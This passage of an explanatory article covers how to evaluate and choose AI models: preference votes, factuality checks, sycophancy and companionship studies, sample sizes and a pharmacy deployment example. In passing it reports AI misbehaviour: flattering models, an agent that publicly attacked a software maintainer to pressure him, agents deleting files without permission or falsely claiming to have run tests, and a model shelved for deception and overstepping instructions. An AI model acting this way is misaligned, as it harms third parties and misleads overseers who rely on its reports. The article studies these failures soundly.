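where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and *T* is a constant that makes these results about as spread out as the votes. A response without checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one. If neither response makes such a claim, the battle counts only as a vote.

Arena then fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to both kinds of result, giving factuality a weight *w*, which is 25% by default. For two models, the combined win rate is roughly

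(1 − *w*) × share of votes + *w* × average factuality result.

Suppose A gets 40% of the votes against B, but its factuality results against B average 70%. At the default factuality weight of *w* = 0.25, A's combined score is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 70% = 47.5%, so B stays ahead. A would lead if *w* were more than a third. Arena's November scores implied that the first-ranked model would get 53.7% of the votes against the tenth. At the default weight, the tenth model would overtake the first if its factuality results against that model averaged more than about 61%.

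By July, Arena had checked more than two million claims. Models made about five claims per response in text conversations, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim responses would be entirely correct (0.87⁵ ≈ 50%), but errors probably cluster, which would make that share higher. Factuality had only a weak positive correlation with preference, and most of the voters' favorite models lost points as the weight on factuality increased. OpenAI's models tended to gain or hold steady, while Anthropic's and Google's tended to fall or hold steady.

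The method is limited because its average treats all claims alike, so a wrong dose counts no more than a wrong publication date. A buyer in medicine or law would need someone to grade errors by the harm they could do.

Preference votes hardly reflect how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and reports how often it guessed instead of declining to answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Although Argon guessed far less often than Opus 5.5, it led by only 14 points in Arena's November text ranking, which implies that it would win 52% of votes between the two.

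The guessing rate doesn't show how often a model is wrong overall, because a model that knows more has fewer questions to guess on. A model that knew 90% of the answers and guessed on 59% of the rest would give 5.9 wrong answers per 100 questions, about as many as the 5.5 from a model that knew half the answers and guessed on 11% of the rest. This may help explain why OpenAI's models did well in Arena's fact-checking even though GPT-6.2 Astra has a high guessing rate, but the two tests also used different models and questions. A buyer should check both the share of wrong answers and the guessing rate, using questions like those its users ask.

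Benchmark scores and user satisfaction sometimes agree. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, collected 776 ratings from people who each talked to one of seven voice assistants for ten minutes. The assistants' average scores on standard tests correlated at 0.85 with users' satisfaction, but with only seven assistants, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to almost 1. Users also complained of long-winded answers and robotic speech, which the tests hardly covered.

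### Why safety votes end in ties

In HUMAINE, 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% for the overall winner. The higher rate could mean that the models behaved about equally well or that the conversations gave people little to judge.

Suppose, under the second reading, that people always call a tie when nothing in the conversation bears on trust or safety, and do so 10% of the time when something does. A 65% tie rate then means that about 39% of conversations contained something that bears on trust or safety, since 1 − 0.39 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65. That share is plausible for chats about sport, cooking and health. A language model that read the conversations judged that 93% had achieved what the user wanted, so only a few went visibly wrong.

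To decide between the two readings, an evaluator could give people conversations that do test safety, such as a request for advice about stopping a medicine. If the tie rate stayed near 65%, users would probably see the models as about equally safe. If it fell sharply, the earlier ties came from the choice of topics. Petrova and colleagues propose such studies on sensitive subjects and high-stakes advice. There are already hints of differences in their votes, which ranked Magistral Medium second on how smoothly the conversation flowed but twelfth on trust, ethics and safety.

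Even if two models tied exactly in preference votes, we would learn little about their rare failures. HUMAINE's roughly 24,000 comparisons amount to about 1,700 conversations per model. If a model did something dangerous once in a thousand conversations, the dataset would contain one or two cases, and the participants might not recognise them.

Researchers therefore test models in deliberately difficult situations. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 37 behaviours in conversations that put the model under pressure over several turns, because recent research has found that such attacks succeed more often than single messages. It grades each model's behaviour instead of marking it right or wrong. The *Alignment Leaderboard*, a public ranking, also covers 37 behaviours, including admitting uncertainty, refusing harmful requests and protecting users' privacy. Narrower tests cover particular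 dangers. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, averages six of them into a Risk Index, described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. One measures how much a model helps with biology questions that could have both peaceful and harmful uses, and another measures how well it resists attempts to get around its safeguards.

### Flattery

People may prefer a response because it flatters them, so preference votes can reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too eager to please.

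Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so it would probably have won a preference vote.

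The experiments measured participants' intentions rather than their actions, and some participants may have been right about their conflict. But one person's account isn't enough to establish who is right, so a chatbot that always takes the user's side will sometimes be wrong.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues had 3,285 people talk to chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them on a political topic. People preferred the agreeable chatbots, which left them with more extreme views and greater certainty. They also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. Adding a question about bias to the voting form would therefore increase the agreeable model's advantage.

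A better test does not depend on the user's opinion. The evaluator can write two accounts of each dispute in a set, one from each party's point of view, and ask the model who is right. If the model sides with the narrator both times, at least one of its answers is flattery. If this happened in 30% of 200 disputes, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. The evaluator should also count how often the model sides against the narrator both times, since a developer could otherwise improve the score by making the model disagree with every narrator.

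### Companionship and loneliness

It is harder to say whether friendly, companion-like chatbots harm people, partly because the effects may take weeks to appear. Several experiments have run for that long, and their results are mixed.

Kirk, who led the work on PRISM, worked with Davidson and other colleagues on trials with 3,532 people, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted a model internally to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. People found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most appealing and became most attached to them, but a month of use did not discernibly benefit their psychological and social health. An evaluator who relied on ratings would have chosen a version that people wanted to keep using but that did them no measurable good.

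In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, for personal, impersonal or unrestricted conversations. After four weeks, the people who had used it most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The assigned conditions are better evidence of cause and effect, but their results were less clear. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence.

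Other studies found no harm, or even a benefit. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. With about 90 people per group, though, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a small effect in either direction. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that a chat with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that some relief continued over a week of use.

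These findings may be compatible. A conversation can make someone feel less lonely that evening without changing how lonely they are a month later. The findings show that liking a companion chatbot is poor evidence of being better off with it, though they don't support a general claim that these chatbots make people lonelier. A company that offers a companion chatbot should randomly assign new users to different versions and give them the same wellbeing questionnaire at the start and after several weeks.

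### Experts and first impressions

Ordinary voters can tell whether they understood an answer, but spotting its errors may take a specialist. Hosking and colleagues cite research on programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

Mixing specialists into a general vote doesn't help much. Suppose that 80% of specialists prefer model A because it is more accurate, while 60% of other users prefer B because it is easier to read. If specialists cast 5% of the votes, A gets

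0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 40% = 42%,

and their objection to B almost disappears. A separate panel would make it plain. With 100 independent votes from specialists, the margin of error on the 80% would be about 8 percentage points.

Specialists shouldn't simply outvote everyone else, because a doctor can better judge whether an explanation of a diagnosis is correct, but the patient can better judge whether it makes sense. An evaluator can have doctors reject models that make too many serious mistakes, then let patients choose among the rest.

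People can ask expert-level questions without being able to check the answers, so difficult prompts are not a substitute for expert voters. This limitation applies to Arena's December 2025 comparison of models on general and "expert" prompts, in which Arena said the expert prompts were a good way to tell leading models apart.

Users also vote before some problems appear. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that conversations as short as HUMAINE's can't show whether a model stays consistent or gets worse over a long conversation. Users of a coding assistant may vote for the program that runs immediately and discover a month later that nobody can maintain it.

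Preference votes don't capture the experience of people who give up before voting. On DSArena, the slower report won 69% of the time. But of the users who stopped an unfinished report because the other one was ready, 81% did so within ten minutes. Only people who were willing to wait are counted in the vote, so it can make a slow model look better than it would to everyone else. An evaluator could capture this by assigning each user one model for several weeks and recording abandoned tasks, corrections and whether people came back.

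### Effects on other people

A chatbot can also please its user while harming other people. Suppose a restaurant owner asks for fifty fake customer reviews. Model A writes them, and the owner rates it 85 out of 100. Model B declines, offers to draft an email asking real customers for reviews, and gets 40. If 1,000 diners then read the fake reviews and each loses the equivalent of a tenth of a point by choosing a worse restaurant, they lose 100 points in total, more than the owner's gain of 45. The diners don't rate the models, and surveying every restaurant owner in the country would only make A's lead more certain. Flattery has a similar effect, since part of the harm falls on the people the user quarrels with.

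The stakes are higher with *agents*, models that carry out tasks by themselves using other software. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free charting program. When a volunteer who maintains the program rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. The agent's owner might have rated how well it wrote code, but the volunteer was not a user, so users' ratings could have missed the attack.

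### From votes to behaviour

Arena now ranks agents partly by what happens in real sessions. On 22 November 2026, its *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. The signals include whether the agent completed the task, how often users praised it or complained, how easy it was to steer and how reliably it ran commands. Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points but was seventh in that week's text ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the text ranking, was seventh on the Coding Index. Some of the difference arises because coding tasks differ from ordinary conversation. Praise and complaints also still depend on what users notice.

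The Alignment Index, which Arena introduced on 8 October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions, checking for behaviour that users would object to if they knew about it. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't. A response with such a false claim could easily win a vote, because users would rather read that all tests passed than that nobody ran them.

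The index covers an average of about 3,300 sessions per model, which is enough to measure how often a fault occurs to within about a third of a percentage point if the true rate is 1%. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would probably not appear, so researchers have to look for it deliberately. Anthropic did this in summer 2026 by testing agents in controlled situations designed to bring out harmful behaviour. Controlled tests can reveal a failure before it harms anyone, but they don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. A company that gives an agent access to its files needs both kinds of evidence, and should limit what the agent can delete until it has both.

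## Deciding which model to deploy

Votes, ratings and safety tests can favour different models, so a company should settle how to use each kind of evidence before it sees the results. A sensible procedure has eight steps:

1. Describe the users and what they will ask the model to do.
2. Set minimum standards for safety and accuracy, and drop any model that fails them.
3. Reweight public preference data to match the users.
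4. Run a blind test on the service's own prompts.
5. Add cost and speed.
6. Check how the worst-served group fares.
7. Try the chosen model on a small share of live traffic.
8. Keep the old model ready in case the new one has to go.

The standards come early because there is no point in collecting thousands of votes on a model that the company can't use.

The description of users and tasks determines which public results are relevant. In HUMAINE, for example, Petrova and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 3 ranked second on reasoning but eighth on communication style. The reasoning rank matters more for a service that checks students' proofs, and the communication rank matters more for one that helps people write condolence letters.

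### Standards before votes

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had to withdraw within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well in automatic tests. The company had also run an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users got the new version and their ratings, choices and usage were compared with other people's. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the users' response and finished the release on Friday 25 April. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

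Users liked the model's flattery, so a larger user test would not have prevented this. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a good result was weak evidence that the model was good for people. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

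OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to its testers. But it doesn't report how often such doubts turn out to be wrong, and a company that stopped every release because someone felt uneasy would also hold back good models. Turning the doubt into a test would be better, such as counting how often the old and new versions side with both parties to the same dispute. OpenAI has since promised to treat deception, false statements and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good.

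When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it had already introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. Alignment tests check whether a model does what people intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that later that month the company shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. People had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But the model did badly on alignment tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its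 instructions without checking back. These objections would have remained even if users had preferred the model.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agrees with the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. A more practical reason for buyers not to rely on a developer's standards is that the developer didn't write them for the buyers' users.

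Suppose a pharmacy wants a chatbot that makes serious errors in fewer than 1% of its answers about medicines. If pharmacists check *n* answers and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The pharmacy therefore needs about 300 answers without a serious error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.1%.

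### Reweighting public votes

Suppose the pharmacy is choosing between models X and Y. In a public dataset, X beats Y in 56% of votes by younger people and 44% of votes by older people. Since 70% of the voters are young, X leads overall:

0.7 × 56% + 0.3 × 44% = 52.4%.

But 70% of the pharmacy's users are older, so post-stratification gives

0.3 × 56% + 0.7 × 44% = 47.6%.

The pharmacy's users would prefer Y, although nobody's vote has changed.

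Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it relies mostly on the smaller group. With 10,000 public votes, 3,000 of them from older people, the margin of error on the 47.6% is 1.3 percentage points, about the same as with 5,700 votes from the right mix of people. That margin is small enough to conclude that Y is ahead. With 1,000 public votes, the margin would be 4.1 points, and either model could be ahead.

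The pharmacy also has to decide whether to count people or conversations. Suppose each younger user has seven conversations a week and each older user has three. Younger people, who are 30% of the users, then have half of the conversations, and X and Y tie at 50%. Counting conversations makes sense for estimating how often a reply will please someone, but counting people is better if the pharmacy wants to give everyone equal weight.

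### Predicting preferences from benchmarks

Votes are expensive to collect, while benchmark results already exist for thousands of models. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tested whether these results could predict preferences if some questions counted for more than others:

model's score = sum over all questions of weight × result on that question.

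Suppose one model gets 90% on maths and 60% on reading, and another gets 70% and 75%. With equal weights, the first model leads 75 to 72.5. If maths has a weight of 0.2 and reading 0.8, the second leads 74 to 66.

A program finds the weights from pairs of models for which the preferred one is already known. It minimises the sum over these pairs of

ln(1 + e^(−[score of preferred model − score of other model])).

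This is the same calculation as a Bradley–Terry fit, except that each model's score has to come from its benchmark answers. The weights can therefore rank a model that nobody has voted on.

Gutierrez and colleagues used results from 4,364 models on 21,065 questions. They learned the weights from models with fewer than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and tested those weights on larger models. The table shows how often each method ranked a pair of the larger models correctly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

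| Preference to predict | Plain average | Best single task | Reweighted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, first measure | 54.2% | 67.5% | 77.8% |
| Helpfulness, second measure | 48.0% | 62.1% | 62.0% |
| Honesty, first measure | 55.9% | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| Honesty, second measure | 56.7% | 67.9% | 74.6% |

So reweighting can work, but the preferences in this experiment came from reward models rather than human votes. The reward models scored each model's answers to a separate set of prompts. On the second measure of helpfulness, reweighting did no better than picking the single most relevant task. The percentages also cover all pairs of large models, including very unequal ones, so a buyer choosing between two close candidates should expect lower accuracy.

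The method also needs a lot of data, from roughly 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. As few as 20 models could have been enough, but Gutierrez and colleagues could identify the right 20 only in hindsight.

The evidence from human ratings is encouraging but limited. Gan and colleagues fitted weights to small, carefully chosen sets of test questions for voice assistants, which raised their scores' correlation with users' satisfaction from 0.85 to 0.98. However, people had rated only seven assistants, too few to show how well the weights would predict ratings of new ones. For now, reweighted benchmarks are more useful for shortlisting models than for choosing which one to deploy.

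### How many votes a blind test needs

Public voters may differ from the pharmacy's users in ways that nobody recorded, so the pharmacy should also test the shortlisted models on its own users and prompts. The number of votes it needs depends on the smallest lead it wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate *p* with the usual 95% test,

votes = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

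For a win rate of 52%, this is [(0.98 + 0.42) / 0.02]² = 70² = 4,900 votes.

| Better model's true win rate | Votes until the margin of error equals the lead | Votes for an 80% chance of detecting the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 9,600 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 2,400 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 380 | 780 |
| 60% | 96 | 190 |

With the numbers in the middle column, a test would miss the lead about half the time.

The pharmacy needs about 4,900 independent votes that pick a winner. If a quarter of comparisons end in ties, it needs about 6,500 comparisons to get them. If each person votes five times and the correlation between one person's votes is 0.2, it needs about 8,800 votes, not counting ties, from about 1,760 people.

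Confirming that Y beats X by 52.4% to 47.6% would take about 3,400 votes, which may be more than the pharmacy can collect. But if a smaller test of 400 votes splits evenly, the pharmacy can be fairly sure that neither model would lose by more than 55% to 45%, and might reasonably choose the cheaper one.

### Cost, speed and a failed standard

If X costs 1 cent per conversation and Y costs 3 cents, Y costs $2 more per 100 conversations. The pharmacy's users would prefer Y's replies in 52.4 of those conversations and X's in 47.6, a net gain of 4.8. Each extra preferred reply costs $2 / 4.8, or about 42 cents. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, using Arena's November scores and costs, gives about 30 cents.

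The pharmacy needs ratings as well as votes, because whether 42 cents is a good price depends on how much better the preferred replies are. For a user who has 20 conversations a week, Y would cost the pharmacy 40 cents more per week than X. Participants in the PRISM-X study said they would pay 43 cents more per week for a chatbot they rated 5.8 points higher. On that rough basis, Y would be worth its price if users rated it at least five points above X.

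Speed should be part of the blind test. Many tests hold back the faster reply until the slower one is ready, which hides a difference that users would notice every day. The pharmacy should show some participants the replies at their normal speed.

A company that divides its traffic between models can set limits on the cost, delay or benchmark performance of the whole mixture. Khalaf and colleagues show that these limits can be added to the program for calculating robust lotteries, which protect the worst-served group. In their test on Arena votes, robust lotteries protected that group better than ordinary maximal lotteries at every budget.

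However, these limits apply to averages, which is unsafe. If X makes serious errors in 0.3% of answers and Y in 2%, sending 60% of requests to X and 40% to Y gives an average serious error rate of 0.98%. That meets the pharmacy's 1% limit, even though 40% of requests go to a model that fails it. Each model should have to meet the limit on its own.

Suppose pharmacists checked 1,000 answers from each model and found 3 serious errors from X and 20 from Y. The 95% interval for the error rate is about 0.1% to 0.9% for X and 1.2% to 3.1% for Y. Y fails the standard, so the pharmacy should deploy X, even though Y would get most of its users' votes. The votes don't justify an exception, because users asking about medicines often can't tell which answers are wrong. If the pharmacy had run this check first, it could have skipped the blind test of Y.

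### The worst-served group

Without Y, older users get the model they like less, but the 44% win rate doesn't show how much less. If they rate X at 66 and Y at 68, the difference is small. If many of them can't follow X's explanations, the pharmacy should instruct X to use simpler language and test it again before release.

Looking for the worst-served group also produces false alarms. Suppose 3,400 votes are split evenly among ten groups. Each group's win rate has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, so the lowest of the ten will be about 4 points below average even if all the groups have the same tastes. The pharmacy should collect new votes from a low-scoring group before acting on its result.

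It may also need to recruit extra people from small groups. A group that makes up 5% of users would supply only 170 of the 3,400 votes, which would give a margin of error of 7.5 points.

### Live traffic and a way back

In a live test each user gets only one model, as in ordinary use, so the pharmacy can see whether people finish what they came to do and whether they return. But comparing two separate groups takes more data than asking one group to choose between the models. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in satisfaction from 50% to 52%, the pharmacy needs ratings from about 9,800 users of each model. If only one conversation in 50 gets a rating, that means about 980,000 conversations across both.

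A small service will never collect that many, but it can still use a live test to find serious faults. If it has 200,000 users and gives the new model to 1% of them, a fault that affects one user in 500 will probably affect about four of these 2,000 people, and there is a 98% chance that it affects at least one. Someone still has to notice the fault, so the pharmacy should read a sample of the conversations. It should also decide before the test which problems would end it.

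OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update in about a day because it still had the previous version. It first changed the model's system prompt, which reduced the harm while it prepared the full reversal. A company that rents its model from a developer should check how long the old version will stay available and keep the prompts and settings that worked with it.

Removing an old model can upset users even when the new one is better on average. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmth and others because they had built their work around it. Within days, OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had underestimated how much some of the things people liked about GPT-4o mattered to them, even though GPT-5 performed better in most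 ways. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

It is hard to judge from this how many people lost out. Angry users are more likely to post than contented ones, so the protest probably exaggerated the demand for GPT-4o. But the 0.1% probably understates it, because most users didn't pay and so couldn't choose the model. A blind test wouldn't have answered the question, since people who don't know which model they are using can't report that they miss the old one. A company could learn more by first removing the old model for a small random group of its regular users and checking after a few weeks how many had adapted, complained or left.

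### One model, several models or personal settings

Suppose the developer fixes Y, and the new version meets the pharmacy's standard with the same price and win rates. The pharmacy can then use either model or both. The table compares the options with giving everyone X, assuming that younger and older users have the same number of conversations.

| Option | Extra cost per 100 conversations | Net gain in preferred replies | Cost per extra preferred reply |
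|---|---|---|---|
| Y for everyone | $2.00 | 4.8 | 42 cents |
| X for younger users, Y for older users | $1.40 | 8.4 | 17 cents |

Using both models is cheaper than giving everyone Y and pleases more people. It also takes fewer votes to justify. About 540 votes from each age group, or 1,080 in total, give an 80% chance of detecting each group's preference, whereas finding the better single model takes 3,400 votes.

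But the pharmacy would have to test and maintain two models, and it would have to know its users' ages. At 100,000 conversations a month, using both models saves $600 compared with using Y alone, which may not cover the extra work. One model is the better choice for a small service, or when the same model leads in every large group. Several models, whether the company chooses them as a portfolio or divides traffic by lottery, are worth the extra work when groups differ widely. They work best when the company can tell who needs which model, as it can with languages and types of task.

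Personal settings are better when people differ mainly in how they like an answer written. Two customers of the same age may want answers of different lengths, and a single model can write both. OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". A setting also lets people choose, so the company doesn't have to guess what they want.

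Settings should not let users opt out of the minimum standards. A new setting can also bring back an old fault. For example, a "supportive" tone may make a model more likely to flatter. If the pharmacy offers three lengths and three tones, it has nine combinations to test. At 300 answers per combination, its pharmacists would have to check 2,700.
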